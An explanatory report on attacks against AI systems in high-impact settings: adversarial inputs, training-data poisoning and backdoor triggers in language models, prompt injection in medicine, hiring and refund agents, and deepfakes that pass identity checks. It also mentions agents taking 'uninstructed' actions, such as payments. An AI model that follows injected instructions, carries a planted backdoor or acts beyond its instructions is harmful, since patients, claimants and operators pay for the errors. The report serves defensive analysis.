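# Attacks on AI systems in high-impact use: how they cause errors, why harm builds up before detection, and what protects against them

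## Attacks on AI systems in use: terms and background

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it err, stall or leak information. Such attacks matter most in high-impact uses, where a wrong output can seriously affect someone's health, safety, money, rights or access to services (statutory definitions vary). Models in these settings now read scans, verify identities and approve payments. Because they work quickly and in similar ways, a single weakness can produce the same wrong decision many times before anybody notices.

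An imaginary but realistic public office uses AI to process claims for unemployment benefit. Claimants fill in a form online, upload payslips and identity papers, and attach letters from former employers. A language model summarises the letters. A separate scoring model approves most claims with no person involved, and staff check a small sample afterwards. The supplier occasionally retrains the scoring model on the office's own past decisions. The office's deployed AI system consists of the models together with the software, data feeds, accounts and people around them. An attacker can reach this system by four routes.

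### The four routes

The attack most readily available to a dishonest claimant is a crafted input, which is designed to make a model make a mistake. The research literature calls this an adversarial example. It might be a doctored payslip that the model misreads although a clerk would read it correctly. Using such an input against a trained model is called evasion.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people claiming benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes, which are AI-generated likenesses. The figure includes only the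 attempts ID.me caught, not those that got through. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Data poisoning is a slower attack that involves tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up, so that the model errs later. If a fraud ring can get enough misleading records into the office's history of decisions, the next version of the scoring model learns false patterns from them. In a more refined form, the attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model behaves normally on ordinary claims, so routine testing may well miss the problem. This requires a second point of access, since somebody has to plant the pattern in the training data and later present the trigger in a live claim.

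The employers' letters make prompt injection possible. In this attack, a language model follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat as data. The injection is indirect when the text sits in a web page, email or file, as it would here, and direct when the attacker types it to the model. Models are vulnerable because developers supply instructions and data through the same channel, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. They also point out that indirect injection often harms the model's own user, who may never see the injected text.

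Finally, intrusion is a conventional cyber-attack on the accounts, software or suppliers around a model. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Someone with a stolen supplier password could lower the score a claim needs for approval, replace the model file, or corrupt the step that turns a form into numbers. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that such attacks are often more practical than the mathematical ones that dominate the academic literature.

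They add an important condition, "assuming cyber access". Any claimant can upload a doctored payslip, but breaking into the supplier's network is a crime that takes some skill. Still, attackers have many ways to get access. In early 2024 more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public repository from which developers download models, and such models were still appearing there a year later. In late 2022 an attacker slipped a hostile package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, and the package collected users' names and files. Running hostile code or stealing files doesn't in itself change what a model decides, but an intruder who has got that far is well placed to change it.

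### How NIST classifies attacks

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues trace work on evasion back to 1988 and on poisoning to 2006, and they put the number of papers in the field since 2021 at more than 11,000 as of July 2024.

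The two main stages are training, when a model learns from data, and deployment, when it works on new cases. The goals follow the usual division in computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as approval of a false claim. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system promptly. One kind feeds the system inputs that take excessive computing to process, so honest claimants have to wait. An attack on confidentiality extracts information, either claimants' records or details of how the model works. The taxonomy lists these attacks under "privacy", as is common in the field.

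These goals overlap. Attackers often extract a model as a step towards another goal, because they can practise attacks on a close copy in private and then use the results against the original.

Access means what the attacker can control or reach, and it differs by route:

| Route | Stage | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted input | Deployment | Control of the input that the model judges |
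| Data poisoning | Training, or deployment if the model looks things up | Control of some training records or reference documents; for a backdoor, usually also of a later input |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Direct use of the model, or control of something it will read |
| Intrusion | Any | A way into an account, machine or supplier |

The row on intrusion goes beyond the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity classifications. They accept, though, that many AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds of attack. The distinction is of little use to someone running a benefit office, because the office loses money in both cases.

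Attacks are classed by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can often fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An online service may answer that many in minutes, but at the office every query is a claim in somebody's name. A thousand near-identical claims should attract attention there, if anyone reviews claims together rather than one by one.

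Predictive and generative systems can be attacked in different ways. A predictive system returns a label or a number, such as "approve", "refuse" or a fraud score, and an integrity attack can at most change which one it returns. A generative system produces new text, images or other content, often takes free text as input, and may fetch documents while it works. This gives attackers more places to insert malicious content, and the output can go wrong in more ways. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds another attacker goal, enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

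Generative applications also differ in how their models are supplied. Many are built on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that one company trains and others adapt. A weakness in a foundation model can reappear in everything built on it.

Stakes rise again with agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. If the office let its language model issue payments as well as summarise letters, a successful injection would no longer stop at a misleading summary. In March 2025 security research on agents was still at an early stage. The draft of a new edition, which NIST (2026) put out for comment in November, concentrates on agents and gives attacks on them their own index. (NIST's recent documents write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones wrote AI.)

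### What is not an attack

A model can approve a false claim even when no one has attacked it. The taxonomy excludes this kind of ordinary inaccuracy. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 specialists, likewise lists cyber-attacks on AI systems separately from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

Agents make it harder to tell attacks from other failures, because an agent may break its operator's rules without any outsider's help. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls an agent's action "uninstructed" if neither its operator nor any adversary directed it. Suppose an agent transfers money to a stranger. This is an attack if the agent was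 following an instruction hidden in an email, and a failure of control if no one directed the transfer.

The distinction is clear in principle but can be very hard to apply. The office's staff see a payment that should not have gone out, and the payment record doesn't show whether anyone caused the error on purpose. They may have to investigate for some time before they know which kind of problem they have. The remedies differ, because retraining on better data will fix some honest errors, but an attacker can adapt to it.

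Using AI to commit a crime is different from attacking an AI system. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. In June, another attacker used AI agents to test malicious software against security products. A break-in that uses AI counts as an attack on an AI system only if the attacker is targeting one, which sometimes happens. The deepfakes shown to ID.me belong in both categories because AI produced the images and AI judged them.

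### From the first move to repair

The timeline of an attack by any route starts when the attacker first tampers with something or submits a crafted input. First harm occurs when a wrong output takes effect, which at the office means when the first false claim is paid. The first signal is the first visible trace of trouble, perhaps a letter from a citizen who has learned that somebody claimed benefit in her name. Detection occurs when someone recognises that trace as a sign of an attack. Containment is the point at which the attack can do no more harm. Repair is the remaining work of recovering money, deciding claims again and retraining the model on clean data.

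Dwell time is the period from the start of the compromise to its detection, and time to containment is the period from detection until the attack can do no more harm. Losses keep growing during both periods.

Different attack routes lengthen different parts of this timeline. An attack with a crafted input may cause its first harm minutes after it starts. Poisoning has no effect until the supplier retrains the model, and a backdoor can lie unused for as long as the attacker likes. The time between first signal and detection depends more on the organisation than on the attacker, since a single complaint looks like a clerical mistake and can sit in a queue. It also depends on delayed outcomes, the true results of decisions that become known only later. For example, the office may not learn that a claim was false until the tax records for that year arrive.

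For defenders, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers preparation, detection, response and recovery for computer incidents in general. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, add a separate reporting stage and call for a check on containment before an agent resumes work.

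These procedures don't fit AI systems well. 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the NIST workshop's findings, reports that defenders struggle to spot prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour while the system is running. Isolating one machine may not contain a compromised agent that has access to many tools and services. Investigators also have trouble reconstructing what happened, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. At the office, for example, someone could put a suspicious letter through the language model again and get a good summary.

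### Where people check the decisions

Human review means that a person checks an AI system's outputs. A clerk can confirm each approval before it takes effect. A supervisor can watch the system as it works and step in, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. Staff can also audit a sample of decisions afterwards, or reconsider a decision when someone appeals.

The benefit office reviews a sample of claims after they are decided, which cannot prevent the first wrong payment. These reviews can give the first sign that something is wrong, but if the sample is small and false claims are rare, a long time may pass before a reviewer sees one. Reviewing claims before the decision could prevent the harm altogether, but the office would lose much of the speed it bought the model for.

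One compromise is to have people review only the cases the model is unsure about. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords, which passed its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 inputs that attackers had crafted by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. With this routing, people do see some attacks, but an attack that left the detector confident would not have reached the analysts or been counted in the study. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it.

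### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output or action, but under conditions the researchers chose. Vassilev and colleagues say results often cannot be compared across papers. Tests on commercial products show that a real system can fail, but seldom how often. Theoretical results are general but depend on their assumptions. One example is the proof NIST (2026) announced in June, which extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating. Experiments on reviewers take place away from the pressures of the job. Case reports, counts and surveys include only attacks that somebody noticed. Evaluations of defences cover only the attacks the evaluators thought to try. Laws set out what organisations must do, and audits record what they say they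 do. No one of these sources can establish all three things needed to judge the danger to a place like the benefit office: that an attack is possible, that people attempt it, and that the existing checks would miss it.

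## Laboratory experiments: how crafted inputs make models err

Much of what researchers know about evasion comes from image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. By 2014 Szegedy and colleagues had found that a classifier that did very well in tests could misjudge a picture after changes too small for a person to see. The same altered picture often fooled other classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks make these errors because they behave too much like simple sums. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too convoluted, so that a tiny change in the input could produce an unexpected output.

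### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score passes a threshold, the answer is yes. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input by the same small amount, e, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

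or e times the sum of the absolute weights.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a model 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and e is 0.02, the score shifts by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. Each pixel changes by 2% of the brightness range, about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, and no single change is visible. Together, though, the changes can move the score from −1 to +1, which raises the probability from 27% to 73% if the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula.

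The effect depends on having many inputs. The score for a form with thirty numerical fields and weights of the same size would shift by only 0.006, so an attacker can shift the score far more through invisible changes to a scanned payslip than through equally small changes to a short form. The effect also depends on every change moving the score in the same direction. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, random changes of 0.02 up or down would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still get a crafted one wrong.

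Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though not linear, are close to it because developers choose designs that are easy to train. Their method uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient shows how a slight change in each input affects the model's error. On pictures of handwritten digits, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A neural network got 89.4% of the crafted digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. For one photograph, a change about the size of the smallest step an image file records was enough to cause an error.

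The attacker in these tests knew the whole model and controlled every dot of the picture. Knowledge of the exact model turned out to be less necessary than it sounds. When Goodfellow and colleagues crafted digits against a second network, the first one still got 40.9% of them wrong. Somebody looking at such a picture would see the digit that was always there, and would find the error only by comparing the model's answer with their own reading. (Whether radiologists can spot altered scans is a separate matter, which researchers have tested on radiologists.)

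The linear explanation of what happens inside a network has not held up completely. A common type of network consists of many flat pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that the original picture and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the claim that networks fail because they are locally flat, but many small pushes can still add up, since a surface made of many flat pieces can slope steadily one way.

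### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that trained models give weight to details no person would use because those details help predict the right answer. Training rewards accuracy, so a model learns any pattern that improves it, including patterns that mean nothing to people.

In their definitions, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the strength of a pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every picture. A useful pattern that is not robust improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

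Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in a wrong category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the result looked badly mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". They trained a new model on the altered photographs and tested it on untouched ones with correct labels. The model classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% expected from guessing.

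A stricter version used a fixed wrong label for each category, such as "cat" for every dog. A model that learned from the visible content would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero, but the new model scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must have carried information about the categories that also holds for ordinary photographs.

This also helps explain why one crafted picture can fool several models, since models trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled collection were also fooled most often by pictures crafted against another network.

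Ilyas and colleagues cite a researcher who built adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns, so the patterns are only one cause among others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are real features. Still, the mislabelling experiment is hard to dismiss, and it matters to anyone buying a model for its accuracy, because some of that accuracy may come from the same patterns an attacker would use. At the benefit office, a model that checks payslips might have learned to rely on faint marks left by common payroll software, which no clerk would think to look at.

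### Planting a pattern during training

If a model will learn any pattern that predicts the answer, an attacker can supply one. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it sees. Suppose an attacker plants a few examples in which a rare phrase always comes just before a certain kind of text. The model learns this connection as it learns any other, and the phrase becomes the trigger of a backdoor.

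An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger, by adding false statements about a subject to its training data and hoping the model will repeat them to everyone who asks. The two kinds of poisoning, with and without a trigger, leave different traces, and researchers have tested both on language models.

Earlier work on backdoors measured the poisoned text an attacker needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. By this measure large models looked safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters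 (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models generally trained on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, in which random gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then to produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated a rise of 50 as a clear success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

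Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a particular purpose. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Nobody tested a scoring model like the benefit office's, but if the result carried over, adding more honest claims to the archive would not weaken the attack.

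The attacker in this study could write a few hundred training documents freely and later present the trigger. Routine tests would probably have missed the backdoor, because the fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Any reader would notice the gibberish that the trigger produces. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but a criminal would prefer an output that looks ordinary, such as "approve". Before releasing a model, developers train it further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives this step. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

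A study by Alber and colleagues at New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, added false statements to training data without using a trigger. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team worked with The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had a language model write convincing medical misinformation and put it into copies of the collection. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on the chosen topics, then tried progressively smaller amounts. When false text made up 0.001% of all the training data, more than 7% of the resulting model's answers still contained incorrect information.

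That 7% includes errors the model would have made anyway. The poison's own effect was smaller. In a passage Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, repeats the figure. Neither account makes clear whether it means 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% more than before, and the second would be a far weaker result.

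The attacker here needed only to publish text that somebody would later collect for training. Tangermann reports that the 2,000 articles cost five dollars to generate. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 among the models injected with misinformation. TechSpot, however, reports that the team altered copies of a dataset, and it mentions LLaMA 2 only in a projection. Poisoning a model of that size would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The projection assumes that the amount of poison must grow in proportion to the training data, which Souly and colleagues found to be false for backdoors. The assumption may hold for misinformation, though, because the training data also contains true statements about vaccines that counteract a false one, while clean text contains nothing that counteracts a trigger phrase.

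The poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those benchmarks would not have detected the poisoning. A filter that checked individual answers against a database of medical facts was more effective, catching 91.9% of the harmful content in the team's own simulation. Patients have no such filter and could not tell from the wording alone that a statement about vaccines was false.

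### Why language models mistake data for instructions

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by writing text that the model will read, without invisible patterns or access to training. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so at the benefit office the instruction to summarise a letter and the letter itself arrive one after the other in the same sequence. Developers can put markers around the letter, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. In a standard design, the word "approve" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether the office or the claimant wrote it. A programmer can protect a database from SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and other text.

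*ASIDE* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a standard model does not enforce any separation between instructions and data. It proposes a design in which data tokens enter the model in a different numerical form from instruction tokens, so that their origin is marked from the start.

Training adds to the problem because developers train models to follow instructions. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on text that merely looked like an instruction. The models had to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle passages that were themselves tasks, such as mathematics problems or requests for computer code. A model asked to proofread an exam question may answer it instead. This confusion could arise even when the prompt explicitly distinguished the task from the text. The experiments involved no attacker, so the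 mistake that attackers exploit also occurs with innocent material.

### Injections in medicine and hiring

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in staged conversations with a patient: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through twelve scenarios, three times with an injection and three times without. In the attacked conversations, hidden text added to the patient's message partway through pushed the model towards an unsuitable treatment, sometimes by citing invented research. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Two turns later, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

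Larger models did little better in a smaller follow-up. The researchers tried to get GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

These numbers depend on the attacker having a great deal of access. In the follow-up, the attacker has code running in the patient's browser that changes messages on their way to the model. That attacker could probably also change the replies on the screen, without having to fool the model. The patient would see the message she typed and a fluent answer, and Lee and colleagues consider the injected advice hard to tell from a model's normal output. A pharmacist would very likely stop a thalidomide prescription for a pregnant woman, but a professional might never see the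 suggestion, in another scenario, to take red ginseng for high blood pressure.

Attacks on medical images can require access only to the model's input, which an attacker might get, for instance, at an outside clinic that supplies scans to a hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images of 18 confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, and planted text telling the model to report a healthy organ. They put the text in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Across 594 attacks on four models, the success rate ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o.

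The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so those rates roughly measure how much more often a model missed the cancer under attack. GPT-4o missed 22% of cancers without an attack and 89% with one. No hospital should rely on a model that misses a fifth of obvious tumours, so the experiment is better evidence of a weakness in this type of model than of a flaw in any working diagnostic service.

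Clusmann and colleagues describe the faintest and smallest planted text as not obvious to human observers. Faint text worked as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it weakened the attack on some other models. With Claude 3 Opus, it cut the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%. The researchers had chosen lesions that looked highly suspicious, so a doctor who opened the image would probably see the tumour even without noticing the text. The danger is in a workflow where nobody opens an image that the model has called "healthy".

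In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy, with questions such as whether there was bleeding. When false text was shown throughout the clips, the accuracy of the weakest model, GPT-o4-mini-high, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. The accuracy of the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 0.80 to 0.50, though its answers occasionally included warnings about inconsistent watermarks. The attacker had to control the video between the camera and the model. A surgeon whose own screen was untouched would see the bleeding but not the planted text, and might question why the model had not reported the bleeding.

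Job applicants can attack a screening model through the documents employers ask them to send. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) invented three candidates for a data science post and gave their CVs to two versions of the Qwen 3 model, one of which writes out its reasoning before answering. Both picked the best-qualified candidate. Wirth then added white text on a white background to the CV of the weakest candidate, a supermarket cashier with a business degree. A recruiter would not see the text, but software that extracts text from the CV would pass it to the model. Both versions then recommended the cashier.

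The standard version's errors were easier for a recruiter to notice than the reasoning version's. The standard version credited the cashier with skills that his CV did not mention, which anyone could discover by checking the CV. The reasoning version mostly kept to the facts and argued that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in best at the Mannheim office. That is a matter of judgement, so it is much harder to catch. When the hidden text became more elaborate, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by describing his basic database skills as "reframed". Wirth demonstrates these failures in one model family but reports no success rate, so the study does not show how common they are.

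### Tampering with the task

In most of these experiments, the planted text is meant to take control of the model. A defender who looks for commands where they don't belong can flag legitimate documents, which also contain instructions, and miss malicious ones that influence the model with a plain statement of fact. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Amazon, therefore defines an injection by authority, counting planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make.

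In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims in the submitted evidence that $1,074.99 is due. The attack only requires the agent to enter the wrong amount in a payment it was going to make anyway, without abandoning its task or doing anything unusual.

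The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a supplier or a buyer, who can write only in places that role normally controls and doesn't know exactly what the agent has been told to do. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models, from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Success varied with what the planted text misrepresented:

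| Subject of the planted text | Mean success rate, no defence |
|---|---|
| The goal, as a direct request | 15.0% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% |
| The consequences of a decision | 13.7% |
| The actions available | 19.0% |
| The meaning of a figure | 12.4% |
| The present facts of the case | 18.6% |
| Several of these together | 21.8% |

A false rule stated as fact thus worked better than a direct request. The difference grew when the researchers added software that removes suspicious text. The software cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4% but left that of false statements of fact at 12.1%.

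The 17 per cent rate is far below the figures from medicine, but this attacker had only the access that any customer has. The rate applies only when the agent is working on a task where the planted text matters, which a real attacker could not guarantee. A marketplace that handles thousands of disputes could still lose a lot of money at a fraction of that rate.

Comparing the refund with the order record would reveal the error, but little else would, since the agent uses the expected tool and closes the dispute. Failed attempts were often just as hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues had another model label how two of the agents reacted to the planted text. By their figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly identified manipulation in about 19% of runs and GLM-5 in about 5%. An operator who relied on the agent to report manipulation would miss most attempts, including failed ones that could have served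 as a warning.

### Motives, access and costs

A researcher who designs an attack also decides what the attacker wants, what access the attacker has and what each attempt requires. These choices strongly affect how well a success rate indicates danger. The 94% success rate in medical advice came from an attacker who could rewrite the patient's messages, and the 17% rate came from a customer filling in a complaint. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the extra access helped. But anyone who quotes 94% as the risk to patients is assuming that an attacker has already broken in.

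A job applicant or a buyer who wants another $175 has a clear motive. A seller of red ginseng would gain from the medical attack, but it is harder to say who would gain from a thalidomide prescription. Clusmann and colleagues mention blackmailers, malicious insiders and states engaged in cyberwarfare. Their experiment did not and could not provide evidence about any of these people. Counts of injected text on real web pages are better evidence of what people try.

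The published costs cover only the cheapest part of an attack. The $5 figure covers writing 2,000 medical articles, but not getting them into a developer's training data or past its filters. Researchers can also repeat a failed attack in the laboratory without consequences, whereas a claimant who sends the benefit office a doctored payslip risks prosecution each time.

Most of these experiments also end within a single conversation or task, so they cannot show how harm accumulates. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Individual experiments have studied such attacks. In one, researchers used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Such an entry could influence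 the agent's work weeks later, in a session with no visible connection to the attack.

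## Tests on commercial products and working machines

Researchers who test a finished product must test it as sold, usually without seeing the model or choosing the rest of the system. This removes much of the freedom over test setup that makes laboratory results hard to interpret. It also makes testing slow and expensive, so samples are small and some well-known results come from a single car or app.

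### Road signs and commercial cars

Altered road signs are a standard example in research on crafted inputs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first work to report that such signs could fool a commercial car's sign recognition, and it described the effect as consistent in real driving. Most later researchers tested their attacks only on research models, and those who did use a car tested only one car model.

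Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent cars from leading US brands. The attacks aim to hide a sign from the camera while leaving it visible to people. Like an outside attacker, the team designed printed patterns against publicly available models, then drove each car past the altered signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it mattered. One car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the other three recognised only one of the two, which made five pairs of car and sign. The team tested each pair with all three attacks, designed against each of two public models, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

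Twenty-eight combinations failed every time, and two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on models they were not designed to fool. The inventors' figures did not predict which attacks would work here. One attack had scored 89.8% and had fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. One of the two that succeeded had scored only 18.9%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, so the 6.7% average understates the risk to that car.

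Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars stored a sign's type and position until they had driven past it, even if the sign had been visible for only a second and then out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once.

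Suppose there are five such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each. The chance of hiding a sign at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the chance of making a fake sign register at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The team recalculated results on research models as if those models had the same kind of memory. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. Fake signs made with the second attack's method reached a success rate of 87.6%. The team did not test fake signs, which memory makes easier, on the four cars.

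Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed stop signs had it. Other parts of a product can also interfere with an attack. Software may crop or compress the picture before the model receives it, which can spoil the attack pattern, and a map or a second sensor may contradict the camera. Carmakers keep their designs secret, so Wang and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered or why one car was easier to fool than the research models. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that carmakers are slow to adopt newer models.

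The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At road speed, a camera has less time to detect a sign, which might help the attacker, but rain or blur might stop the pattern from working. The test measured what the car displayed. A driver who is watching the road can still see a stop sign.

### Remote identity checks

A bank that opens accounts through a phone app may have no one watching the applicant and rely instead on a liveness check, software that judges whether the camera is filming a real person who is present. In December 2025 MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published an exercise by the security team of iProov, which sells such checks. According to iProov (2025), the team fed face-swapped video into a financial app in place of the camera's picture. The app accepted the video and verified a fictitious identity.

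*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) adds that this was a simulated sign-up in a test environment. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's cases, dates the exercise to October 2024, more than a year before the announcement. iProov does not name the app or say how many attempts failed, and it has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' checks are weak. The exercise shows that the attack can work, as criminals had already demonstrated in the Shanghai tax fraud, but not how often it succeeds.

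*Seeing is Living?* (2022) reports how often deepfakes passed cloud-based face checks from six large suppliers. The researchers made the deepfakes from a single photograph of each victim. The best fakes passed checks that asked only for a short silent video more than 40% of the time at every supplier that offered such checks, and more than 90% of the time at one of them. Asking for head movements added little security, and at one supplier 80% of fakes still passed. Another supplier's deepfake detector accepted about 60% of the fakes made by one method but only 37% of genuine videos. The researchers sent their videos straight to the checking services, so they did not test any protection that a bank's app might add.

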